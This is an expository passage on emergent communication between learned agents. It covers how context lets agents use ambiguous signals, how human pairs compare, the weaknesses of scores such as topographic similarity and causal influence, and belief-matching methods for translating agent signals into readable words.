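However, ambiguity did not improve the agents' scores on the study's fitness measure. At the lower penalty, target-only senders reached an unambiguous code with an average $V$ of 2.552. Under the higher penalty, that code would have scored $0.999 - 0.1 \times 2.552 = 0.744$. The ambiguous codes that the agents developed at the higher penalty scored 0.743 and 0.744. All twenty runs at that penalty ended with an ambiguous code, even though the penalty only made such codes about as good as explicit ones.

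### How limits on choice do the disambiguating

The target-only sender never knew what the receiver was choosing from, but its ambiguous messages could still work because most of the things the receiver might have mistaken for the target weren't among the options.

Suppose two objects share a signal. When one of them is the target, two of the other eight objects are also present, so there is a one in four chance that its partner is there. The receiver can't confuse the two when the partner is absent, and it is right half the time when both are present, so its accuracy for these targets is 87.5%. If two pairs of objects share signals and the other five objects have their own, the code has seven signals, a target certainty of 7/9 (78%) and an accuracy of 94%. These figures almost exactly match the averages for the target-only sender at the higher penalty.

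A context-aware sender can also recognize the bad quarter of cases and switch to another signal. In nine of the ten runs at the higher penalty, four signals made up more than 99% of what this sender sent. A target-only sender with four signals could succeed at most about 84% of the time. The context-aware sender averaged 89%, and its worst run reached 86%. The receiver's limited choice therefore explains most of the success, and the sender's attention to the context added a few percentage points.

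Główka and colleagues describe one signal that stood for a yellow triangle, a green triangle or a green circle. When only one of these was present, the receiver picked it reliably. When the yellow triangle and the green circle were both present, the signal always meant the triangle. The receiver needed no reasoning to pick the triangle, because it matched the signal better and the sender had learned not to use the signal for the circle in that situation. But when the green triangle and the green circle were both present, the signal could mean either, and the receiver had to guess.

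The other signals followed no single pattern. In one run, one signal covered triangles of every colour, while another covered red circles, yellow squares and sometimes green circles and green squares. No English word would translate the second signal. An outsider could still use it with a table of how often it went with each object and a list of the objects present. Wherever the paper lists the figure, the receiver did no better than a reader with exactly that information.

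### Agents that used context without a penalty

Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2024), in *Context Shapes Emergent Communication about Concepts at Different Levels of Abstraction*, found that context-aware speakers learned to rely on context even though nothing in the reward encouraged it. This finding appears to contradict the no-penalty result above.

The speaker sees ten target objects that all fit a concept, such as "circle" or "blue circle", and has to convey that concept to the listener. The listener gets its own ten targets and ten distractors, shuffled together, and labels each object as a target or a distractor. In a fine context, the distractors share most of the concept's attributes, so the listener has to tell blue circles apart from blue squares and green circles. In a coarse context, they share few or none. A context-aware speaker also sees ten distractors of the same type as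 the listener's, while a context-unaware speaker sees only the targets. Pairs with either kind of speaker labelled more than 96% of objects correctly in training.

For one concept with all four of its attributes fixed, the context-unaware speaker used the same message at every level of context. The context-aware speaker used four different messages and varied them with the context. To measure this across the whole language, Kobrock and colleagues used normalised mutual information between the concepts $K$ and the messages $M$:

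$$\text{NMI} = \frac{H(M) - H(M \mid K)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(K) + H(M)]}$$

The score equals 1 when concepts and messages correspond one to one. Context-unaware speakers scored between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the dataset, and context-aware speakers between 0.86 and 0.90. The gap was clear in the coarsest contexts (0.95 against 0.89) and absent in the finest ones, where both scored 0.95. Kobrock and colleagues call the differences small but reliable.

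Part of the disagreement with Główka and colleagues may come from this measure, because synonyms lower it just as ambiguity does. Główka's context-aware sender with no penalty had an unambiguous code with a signal entropy of 4.23 bits for 3.17 bits' worth of targets. Its NMI would be about $3.17 / 3.70 = 0.86$, which is as low as anything that Kobrock and colleagues found. They do also report a score that only ambiguity lowers, which they call effectiveness. For context-aware speakers it was lower in coarse contexts than in fine ones, so some of their messages probably did cover several concepts. (Context-unaware speakers showed some of the same pattern.)

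The receivers don't explain the difference, since Kobrock's listener also scores each object separately. The contexts and the number of meanings might:

- In Kobrock's game all the distractors in a round share the same number of attributes with the concept, so a speaker that sees them can tell how much detail it needs. Główka's distractors are random, and the sender has to check them one at a time.
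- Główka's agents had nine objects to name. Kobrock's smallest dataset has three attributes with four values each, and any attribute can be fixed or left open, which makes $5^3 - 1 = 124$ concepts. The largest, with four attributes of eight values each, has 6,560. A separate message for every one of them takes a lot of learning, and a speaker that can see the distractors may find it easier to learn to name whatever sets the targets apart.

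If the second explanation is right, the difficulty of learning implicitly penalized larger vocabularies, and context alone did not drive the change. Neither study tested this.

*The Efficiency of Ambiguity* (Briotto, Kobrock and Bruni, 2025), a follow-up study, varied the contexts in which agents learned. Agents that met only fine contexts, or a mixture of fine and coarse, mostly developed one message per concept. Agents that met only coarse contexts relied heavily on abstract terms that could refer to several concepts but were unambiguous in context. This fits the idea that agents learn the distinctions they need and few others. It also means that what agents had to tell apart in training helps predict how ambiguous their protocol is likely to be.

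### Ambiguity as a failure to learn

A message that is ambiguous out of context can work well in context even if the ambiguity serves no purpose. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained a speaker and listener on 363 everyday concepts such as cat, sofa and car, each described by a list of attributes. The speaker saw only the target, and the listener chose among five candidates.

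The speaker could send messages of at most two symbols from an alphabet of 100, which was more than enough to give each of the 363 concepts its own message. It used only 31 messages, each for 11 or 12 concepts on average, yet the listener was right 92% of the time. A reader who couldn't see the candidates could have been right at most 9% of the time (31 in 363), if the concepts came up equally often. This gap between accuracy and target certainty is far larger than any in Główka's study.

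The game didn't penalise a larger vocabulary, and the speaker couldn't see the context, so the speaker wasn't economising or adapting to the listener's situation. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the agents had a hard exploration problem. There are many ambiguous codes, training is likely to reach one early, and switching to a clearer code would raise the reward only slightly. For example, if 363 concepts are spread evenly over 31 messages and the four distractors are random, the chance that no distractor shares the target's message is about 89%. Counting lucky guesses, the listener would be right about 94% of the time.

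When the speaker could use up to five symbols, the number of messages rose to 293 and accuracy rose to 98.2%. With ten symbols, there were 355 messages, nearly one per concept, and accuracy was 98.5%. The ambiguity mostly disappeared and communication improved once the agents had an easier search, which is good evidence that the 31-message code resulted from a failure to learn.

A large gap between accuracy and target certainty therefore shows how much the context contributes, but not why the sender left things out. To find out why, an investigator has to change something, such as the vocabulary penalty, the limit on message length or how much of the context the sender sees, then check whether the ambiguity disappears and how accuracy changes. By this test, the ambiguity in Lazaridou's short messages was harmful. In Główka's study, it was a response to the penalty and roughly neutral for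 fitness.

Lazaridou and colleagues also replaced the random distractors with objects that tend to appear alongside the target in photographs, so that a goat was more likely to come with a sheep or a cow than with a bike. Objects that shared a message then resembled each other less than they had with random distractors (a median similarity of 0.17 instead of 0.43, with messages of up to five symbols), because the agents had to learn to separate things that occur together. An outsider who assumes that a message's meanings are related and guesses the others from one known example would do worse with agents trained in this more realistic setting.

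### How pairs of people compare

The closest human experiment is by Winters, Kirby and Smith (2018), in *Contextual predictability shapes signal autonomy*. They put 120 students in 60 pairs, each with a sender and a receiver. The 16 images combined four shapes with four colours. Everyone first learned made-up names for four of the images, no two of which shared a shape or a colour, so a learner couldn't tell whether a name like "kewa" meant the shape, the colour or both. The pairs then played 96 rounds in which the receiver had to pick one image out of four.

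The experiment varied what the sender could see and how the images differed. In half the pairs, the sender saw all four images, and in the other half it saw only the target. Separately, in half the pairs the four images always differed only in shape, while in the rest they differed only in shape in some rounds and only in colour in others.

Winters and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about the referent $R$ remains given the signal $S$ alone, $H(R \mid S)$, and given both the signal and the context $C$, $H(R \mid S, C)$. In a language with one word per shape, each word covers four images, so the signal alone leaves two bits of uncertainty. Adding the context removes that uncertainty if the images in the context always differ in shape. They call ambiguity counter-functional when both measures are high, because the context doesn't resolve it.

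When the images always differed in shape and the sender could see them, pairs used about four signals and were nearly always right. In the mixed rounds they used about 16, one for each image, even when the sender could see the context. Główka's context-aware networks, by contrast, exploited contexts that were completely random. Pairs in the mixed rounds could also have managed with the four names from training, using them for shapes when shape mattered and for colours when colour mattered, but no pair came up with this. A name that gives both shape and colour works in every round, so people don't have to keep track of which kind of round they are in. Główka's agents had no comparable reason to prefer explicit signals, since they faced no penalties beyond those in the formula.

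In pairs where only shape ever mattered, senders who saw only the target also moved towards context-dependent signals. They started with more explicit names and gradually dropped the colour over the three blocks of the game, apparently because they learned from feedback on right and wrong answers that it made no difference. So a sender can rely on context it doesn't see, as long as the context follows a stable pattern that the sender can learn from results. Winters and colleagues found that the type of context had a stronger effect than access to it. Somebody reading such a pair's messages later couldn't tell from a record of what the sender saw that only shape mattered. They would need a record of what the receiver was choosing from over many rounds.

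### Words that also have to work outside the game

Most words in a human language have a meaning that people can use with strangers and in new situations. *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies what agents need to develop such words when they only practise in context. In training, a speaker and listener both see two objects from the same photograph, often similar ones such as two baseball players, and the speaker has to indicate one of them, the target, with a single word. In testing, the speaker sees only the target, and the listener has to reconstruct it from the word.

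The training objective combines three terms. With $m$ for the speaker's internal representation of the target, $\hat{m}$ for the listener's reconstruction and $w$ for the word, the agents maximise

$$\lambda_U\, E[U] \;-\; \lambda_I\, E\big[\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(m; w)$$

$U$ is success at picking the right object. The middle term penalises poor reconstructions, so a heavy weight on it favours informative words. The last term penalises complexity, which is the number of bits that words carry about the speaker's representations. Training can only approximate this number. The trade-off between the last two terms comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing something while keeping as much as possible of what matters. The three weights add up to 1. Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs with different weights and compared their words with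 the names that English speakers gave the same objects.

| Trained for | Success in context | Reconstruction error without context | Mismatch with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 95% | 20 | 0.84 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| The mixture closest to English | 72% | 0.23 | 0.55 |

(A mismatch of 0 means that the agents' words divide up the objects exactly as English names do, and 1 means that the two are unrelated.)

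Agents trained only to succeed in context did so very well, and their words were almost useless to a listener without the context. The error of 20 probably exaggerates this, because nothing in training encouraged the listener to produce recognisable reconstructions, and the speaker had never had to name an object in isolation. However, the mismatch with English also suggests that the words conveyed little without context.

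The mixture closest to English puts a weight of 0.98 on informativeness, 0.015 on simplicity and 0.005 on success. Agents trained with it were right 72% of the time in a game where guessing gives 50%, so the more human-like vocabulary came with much worse performance. Some pairs of agents that weren't penalized for complexity had words that were informative outside the game and still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they needed a very large vocabulary. Gualdoni and colleagues found their best mixture by searching for the closest match with English, so their result shows that such weights exist but not that agents or people would arrive at them.

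### Agents that start with English words

The agents described so far invented their own signals. *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) instead started with English colour names, which the agents learned from about 12,400 successful rounds of a game between people. In the game, the speaker has to pick out one of three colour chips with one word, and people adapt that word to the other two chips. One person called a chip "green" beside a grey and a blue, but the same chip was called "sage" beside two other greens. The agents then played the game with each other and learned only from whether they succeeded.

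Speakers that could see all three chips learned to use more specific words when the chips were similar, whether they saw the context in the first stage, the second or both. The effect was much weaker than in people. Zhang and colleagues estimate that words became less specific as the choice got easier with a slope between −0.002 and −0.003 for agents, compared with −0.008 for people. Speakers that saw only the target didn't adapt, and pairs trained that way in both stages were the least successful.

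The second stage also changed what the English words meant. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the average colour that each word stood for and the average colour that people use it for. For speakers that saw the context throughout, the mean distance rose from about 20 to 47 on a standard scale of colour difference. For a chip that a person called "sage", one agent said "olive" before playing the game and "purple" afterwards. For a chip that a person called "mauve", one agent went from "brown" to "teal" and another from "brown" to "concrete".

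The reward depended only on whether the listener picked the right chip, so nothing kept the words tied to their English meanings. This drift matters more to an outside reader than invented signals do. A reader who sees a string of binary digits knows to look for a glossary, but one who sees "purple" has no reason to, and will picture the wrong colour even with all three chips in view.

In a second experiment, the agents played only with similar chips, only with dissimilar ones, or with half of each. Agents trained on dissimilar chips used "pink" for a wider range of colours than agents trained on similar chips did. All three groups were almost perfectly accurate when the chips were dissimilar, but only about 70–80% accurate when they were similar. Agents trained on similar chips adapted their words to the context more than the others (a slope of −0.005, against −0.003 for those trained on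 dissimilar ones). However, the slope on the same test had been −0.007 before any of them played the game, so practice with similar chips preserved more of a habit the agents had learned from people.

### What the toy worlds leave out

In these games the context is a short list of objects, and the researchers know every one. They can calculate target certainty because they also know every possible meaning and how often each one comes up. Nobody has that information for "do it the usual way" in a message between two office assistants, where the relevant context might be an exchange from last month. The results show that particular pressures can produce ambiguity, but they don't estimate how common it is among deployed agents, which start with a whole human language and face pressures that nobody has written down as a single penalty.

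The simulated agents also can't ask each other what they meant, so the receiver has to choose based on a one-way message. Główka and colleagues point out that people in conversation ask for clarification and work out meanings together, which might allow even more ambiguity because misunderstandings are easier to repair. The two agents share a reward in all the simulations, so the results can't show how a sender would use ambiguity if it gained from being misunderstood.

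The contexts are also reliable. When a sender sees a context at all, it sees the one that the receiver is choosing from, or in Kobrock's game a different set of objects of the same type. In the six-word code from the previous section, if the sender says "red" or "triangle", whichever fits fewer of the objects present, the receiver picks the right object 93% of the time. If the sender instead chooses the word to suit two distractors that are no longer there, accuracy falls to 76%, the same as for naming the shape without looking. Always saying "red triangle" would give 100% in either case. Agents that sometimes had an outdated view of the context in training might learn to be more explicit, as people were when they couldn't count on one feature being enough, but none of these studies gave a sender a mistaken view of the context.

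## How learned protocols are scored, and where the scores mislead

The simulations in the previous section had two main scores: the receiver's accuracy and target certainty (the best accuracy a reader could reach from the signal alone). Researchers who study learned protocols also use several others. According to *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, most work on scoring concerns whether messages are built from reusable parts and whether agents can handle cases they haven't seen. The field mostly lacks agreed measures of how good a protocol is overall.

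### Task success

Task success is the share of rounds in which the agents do what the game rewards. If the receiver has only the message to go on, success above chance means the messages carried information. This inference is weaker when agents also act in a world, because their reward can rise simply because they act better. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that the fair comparison is with agents trained without a channel. Cutting the channel after training can make a network fail because its input differs from what it saw in training, even if the messages carried no information.

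*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with and without a message channel in a foraging game. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, seeing only the cells next to them, and each learns the score of one of two items. They win if both pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. Agents with a channel can each send one of four symbols at every step. In a hard test where both items had high scores, agents with a channel won 85% of the time and agents without one won 40%. Agents that had no channel but could see each other won 60%, apparently by reading each other's movements. So if messages add little to success, the agents may still be communicating in another way.

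High success also doesn't show what the messages are about. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) rebuilt a game in which a sender and receiver see two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender uses one of 100 symbols to indicate one of the photographs. In one version, both agents saw the same photographs. In the other, the receiver saw a different beaver and a different bayonet, which was supposed to encourage symbols for kinds of object instead of details of a picture.

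The agents were then tested on pairs of random noise images. Agents from the first version scored 100% on their own game and 95% on noise. Agents from the second scored 83% on their own game and 87% on noise, where guessing gives 50%. Their success on noise shows that they weren't communicating about the objects in the photographs. The agents' internal representations of the images agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.98 in the first version) but only weakly with those of the image-recognition network that supplied their input (0.33). For example, the sender represented two similar photographs of avocados as unlike each other, and a cabin and a telephone as nearly the same.

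Bouchacourt and Baroni think the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two images, so that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this". Which image such a symbol picks out depends on the other image in the pair. One piece of their evidence is that the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of noise pairs when they swapped the target. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sender that described only the target, using 100 symbols equally often, would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. A better test would keep the target and replace the other image.

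### New inputs and new partners

To measure generalisation, researchers hold back some combinations of features during training. The agents might train on blue triangles and red circles, and see blue circles only in the test. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, did this in a reconstruction game with objects of two to four attributes and up to 100 values per attribute, holding back 10% of the combinations. Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose with the number of possible objects (a correlation of 0.86). It was zero for objects with two attributes of ten values each, and nearly perfect for the largest sets of objects. A failure to generalise when there are few possible objects may therefore be due more to the small number of objects than to the agents.

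A protocol that generalises to new objects may still work only with the partner it was learned with. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained two foraging agents together, the pair won 98.7% of games, but an agent playing with a copy of itself won 6.5%. Each had learned to read its partner's signals but not its own. Adding a third agent in training raised success with a copy to 94.4%, and letting the original two sometimes play with copies of themselves raised it to 96.8%. The researchers also trained 15 agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours and itself. Success fell gradually as they paired agents further apart in the ring.

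### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues separate two things that communication requires. There is positive signalling if an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. There is positive listening if some message changes how the other agent behaves. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

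$$\text{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The score is zero if the message says nothing about what the agent will do next.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal even when no one is listening. In their game, two agents see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. The payoffs are random in each round, and the agents' interests only partly coincide. The agents' messages predicted their actions, so they seemed to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, and the messages these agents sent still predicted their actions.

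| Speaker consistency | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random message delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents "announced" their plans just as much when nobody could hear them, and earned about the same reward (1.42 instead of 1.43 in the smallest game). As the last row shows, this happened because each agent normally used the same network layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the messages also came to reflect the best action. With separate networks, the effect almost disappeared. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this is common, but they suspect it could happen wherever agents share these layers, as many do.

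Detecting listening takes a message intervention, which means altering the message while holding everything else fixed. Lowe and colleagues' score for this is the causal influence of communication. In each of $T$ test rounds, the evaluator substitutes every possible message in turn, records the receiver's probability of each action, and computes the mutual information within that round:

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\sum_{m} p_i(a,m)\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}$$

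Here $a$ is the receiver's action. By this measure, the message had practically no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

An earlier score, instantaneous coordination, uses the same formula but pools all the rounds before computing it. It can therefore miss communication that depends on context, as it does with the left-middle-right code from earlier sections. Over many rounds, the receiver picks each of the nine objects equally often, whichever of the three words it receives. The pooled mutual information between the word and the object picked is therefore zero, although the word determines the choice in every round. Computed within each round, with the three words equally likely, the mutual information is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, the maximum possible. Lowe and colleagues make the same point with their own game.

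Causal influence scores can also mislead. In the published formula, $p_i(m)$ is the sender's probability of sending each message in that round, so if the sender has settled on one message for the situation, the score is zero however strongly the receiver responds to messages. Giving every substituted message the same weight is better for testing a settled protocol. Influence can also be harmful, since a receiver confused by a message is still responding to it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and defines a stricter version. Nonetheless, the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats causal influence as the test of real communication, because a receiver may ignore even an informative message.

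### Topographic similarity, by hand

Topographic similarity, or topsim, is the most popular score for whether a protocol is compositional, meaning that it builds messages from parts with their own meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues brought it to neural agents from earlier work on language evolution. The score is higher when similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, the evaluator measures how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of differences, which is at most 1.

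Suppose two codes describe the same four objects: a red triangle, a red circle, a blue triangle and a blue circle. In code A, the first letter gives the colour (k for red, m for blue) and the second gives the shape (p for triangle, t for circle). Code B is the same except that the messages for the two blue objects are swapped, so the blue triangle is "mt" and the blue circle is "mp".

| Pair | Features that differ | Letters that differ, code A | Letters that differ, code B |
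|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red triangle, blue triangle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red triangle, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue triangle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue triangle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For code A the columns are identical, so topsim is 1. For code B, both columns have a mean of 4/3. (Each contains only two different values, so using ranks instead of the numbers gives the same answer.) The products of each pair's two deviations from the mean add up to $-2/3$, and the squared deviations add up to $4/3$ in each column, so topsim is $(-2/3)/(4/3) = -0.5$. Yet a receiver that has learned code B will be right every time, because each object has its own message.

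Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is a stricter score that Chaabouni and colleagues introduced. It asks whether each position in the message is about one attribute only. For position $j$, let $I_1$ be the mutual information between the symbol $s_j$ and the attribute it says most about, and $I_2$ the same for the runner-up. With $L$ positions,

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I_1(s_j) - I_2(s_j)}{H(s_j)}$$

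Code A scores 1. In code B, the first letter still gives the colour, but the second letter alone gives no information about colour or shape, so the score is 0.5.

### A good code with a bad score

Suppose each round shows the target and one other object, which differs from it in colour or shape but not both. The sender looks at the pair and names only the feature that differs. If the target is a red triangle and the other object is a blue triangle, the sender says "k". If the other object is a red circle, the sender says "p". The receiver is always right, and the messages are half as long.

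There are eight situations, since each of the four targets can appear in a round where colour matters or one where shape matters. This gives 28 pairs of situations to compare:

| Features that differ between the targets | Pairs with the same letter | Pairs with different letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |

Tied pairs share their average rank. Pairs whose targets differ in zero, one or two features have ranks of 2.5, 12.5 and 24.5, and pairs with the same letter or different letters have ranks of 2.5 and 16.5. The mean rank is 14.5. The products of the deviations add up to 112, and the squared deviations add up to 1,440 and 672, so

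$$\text{topsim} = \frac{112}{\sqrt{1440 \times 672}} \approx 0.11$$

Posdis is exactly zero because, over all the rounds, the single letter carries as much information about shape as about colour. By either score, this code looks almost unstructured, even though an English speaker could learn it from one sentence. The scores are low mainly because of pairs such as "k" and "p" for the same red triangle, which count as different messages for the same meaning when the score leaves out the reason for the difference.

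Conditioning on the context fixes this in two steps. The first is to compare messages only with others from the same kind of round, which raises topsim to 0.5. The second is to count only the features that the context leaves open, so that in a round where colour matters, two red objects count as the same. Topsim is then 1, and so is posdis. In general, the evaluator computes the score within each kind of context $c$, using a distance $d_c$ that covers only the features in play, and averages:

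$$\text{conditional topsim} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\rho(d_c, d_M \mid c)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $d_M$ is the distance between messages. Simply adding the kind of round to the list of features, as if it were a third property of the object, does not work as well. It gives 0.44.

The conditional score is informative about structure only if contexts leave several features open, because any unambiguous code will score 1 when there are only two alternatives. It also requires a record of the context that the sender used. Główka and colleagues take a complementary approach, using separate information measures for how much the context affects the sender's choice of signal and the receiver's interpretation.

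Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, ran a larger test on a similar code. They wrote protocols by hand for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. In the context-sensitive protocol, the sender names the colour, the shape or both, depending on which the receiver needs. This protocol scored poorly on topsim, posdis and most of the other metrics they tried. The exception was tree reconstruction error, which fits an explicitly compositional model to the messages and measures how much the model gets wrong. But this metric depends on choosing a suitable model. With a more flexible one, it failed to detect the structure in the context-sensitive protocol and falsely detected structure in random codes.

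Part of the disagreement is about what "compositional" should mean. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) calls the property that posdis rewards "naïve compositionality", and notes that earlier work classed any language whose symbols depend on context as non-compositional. By that definition the low scores are correct, but English isn't compositional either. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) criticises topsim as too rigid, partly for this reason.

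### Does structure predict anything useful?

Many researchers cared about compositional structure because they expected it to help agents describe new things. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by comparing three structure scores with accuracy on unseen combinations in 141 settings. Only four settings showed a significant correlation for any of the scores, about as many as chance would produce.

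This is not decisive, because most settings had only ten runs. At that sample size, a rank correlation must be about 0.8 to count as significant at the level used, so the tests could easily have missed moderate correlations. The stronger evidence is that some protocols generalised almost perfectly with hardly any measurable structure. In one setting, among protocols with over 98% accuracy on unseen combinations, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

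A high posdis score was a much better sign of generalisation than a high topsim score. Of the protocols that scored above 0.5 on posdis, 90% were more than 80% accurate on unseen combinations, compared with 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topsim.

New receivers also tended to learn more structured protocols faster. The researchers froze senders that already generalised well and trained new receivers to interpret their messages. Posdis correlated at 0.87 with how fast a new receiver learned when it had the same design as the original receiver, and at 0.35 when it was a different type of network.

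Later findings are mixed. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) justifies its use of topsim by citing a correlation of 0.83 with generalisation. But *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that in games with photographs, better generalisation wasn't accompanied by higher topsim, whether it compared the images by a network's features or by a list of attributes. Topsim needs a measure of how different two meanings are, and for photographs there's no obvious one. Even for simple objects, the score depends on choices that vary between studies. *Emergent Language* lists four common distance measures, and Chaabouni and colleagues found that topsim tends to fall when agents have more possible messages.

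### The same scores on language models

Topsim is still in use. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report it for their foraging agents, but warn against trusting their highest value, which came from a population of two and might reflect agents overfitting to a single partner. They also trained simple classifiers that recovered facts such as an item's position from the messages at rates above chance. This is evidence of signalling because it shows that the messages contain the information, but it does not show that the partner uses it.

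Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, applied similar scores to pairs of language models (both gpt-5.4-mini) that had to invent a code over 200 rounds. There were eight objects, and both agents saw the same four candidates in each round. All the agents could see their last 20 rounds, and the researchers varied what other memory they had. The table shows scores over the last 50 rounds for three of the five memory arrangements, with 27 possible messages.

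| Extra memory | Accuracy | Topsim | Objects sharing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared table of past successes | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |
| None | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |

The most accurate pairs had a topsim of zero because they looked up codes in a shared table. The pairs with the highest topsim had the most ambiguous code, and their receivers relied on the candidates to tell objects apart, as the receiver did in the simulation by Główka and colleagues. The ranking is uncertain because there were only three runs per arrangement and topsim varied widely between them, but higher topsim clearly did not mean higher accuracy.

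Topsim in this study also couldn't reflect adaptation to context, because the researchers first reduced each object to its most common message. Yet one sender's notebook described a plan to adapt messages to context: "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." The receiver kept a plain list of whole messages, and the pair was right 88% of the time.

The study's main finding is that pairs were more accurate when they could keep notes. With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87% accuracy and pairs without them 75%. With 64, the figures were 76% and 58%, and doubling the visible history from 20 rounds to 40 did not improve accuracy for the pairs without notebooks in the one run that tested it. So part of the context for these messages was in private notes, which an outside reader would need as well as the list of candidates.

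### What a minimum evaluation would report

No single score covers both whether a message works and who could understand it. At a minimum, an evaluation would report:

- **Task success**, next to the chance level and the success of agents that trained without a channel. Without these baselines, good play can pass for communication. The number of failed training runs belongs here too. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's version with different photographs, only 19 of 100 runs succeeded.
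- **Success on unseen inputs, with unfamiliar partners and on meaningless inputs.** The first two show how far the protocol extends beyond the cases and the pair that produced it. The third can reveal that the messages aren't about what they seem to be about.
- **The effect of altering messages**, measured within each situation, along with whether success falls. Correlations between messages and actions can arise when nobody is listening, and pooling situations can hide a listener who uses the context.
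- **A reader's accuracy with the message alone, and with the message plus the recorded context.** The first figure is target certainty. The gap between the two shows how much an outsider would lose without the context.
- **A structure score only if the question is about structure**, with the distance measures stated and the score computed both with and without conditioning on context. If the conditional score is much higher, the protocol may be orderly in a way that the standard score misses.

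## Turning a learned protocol into words people can read

The scores in the previous section describe a protocol but don't show what a particular signal means. Learned signals have no glossary or bilingual texts, so investigators have to work out the meanings from records of what the agents saw, sent and did.

### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed that a signal and a phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The agents in the paper send each other lists of 64 numbers, called "neuralese". In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The cars might be reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection, and a reader can't tell which from the numbers.

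One simple method is to translate an agent's signal into what people say in the situations where the agent sends it. But a person and an agent may mention different things in the same situation. If human drivers tend to say "hello" at the start of a game, this method could translate an agent's report of its position as "hello".

Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs instead. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $p(z \mid x_a)$ the probability that a speaker who observes $x_a$ sends message $z$. By Bayes' rule, the listener should then believe

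$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The mismatch between a signal $z$ and a phrase $z'$ is the average distance between the beliefs they produce:

$$q(z, z') = \sum_{x_a, x_b} p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')\; D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The sums are too large to compute exactly, so the procedure relies on samples:

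1. Train one model on the agents' games to predict which signal they send in each situation, and another on people's games to predict which phrase they use.
2. Draw a random situation for the speaker and listener, along with several other situations that the speaker might have been in, given what the listener sees.
3. For the signal and for each candidate phrase, work out how strongly a listener should believe in each of these situations.
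4. Measure the distance between the two beliefs, giving more weight to situations in which both the signal and the phrase are likely.
5. Repeat for many samples, and translate the signal as the phrase with the lowest average distance.

A translation could instead aim to make the listener act correctly, but this can require saying something false. In an example from the paper, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" (sides) and "many". The listener must pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches the target's size. "Many" is the more truthful translation of "hexagon", but only "few" reliably gets the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose truthfulness because they want people to form correct beliefs about the system.

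They also proved that this choice has a limited effect on performance in idealised games. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most $D$, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ of reward on average. A mismatch of 0.02 therefore reduces the average reward by at most 0.2, but from 0.5 upwards the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the largest possible loss.

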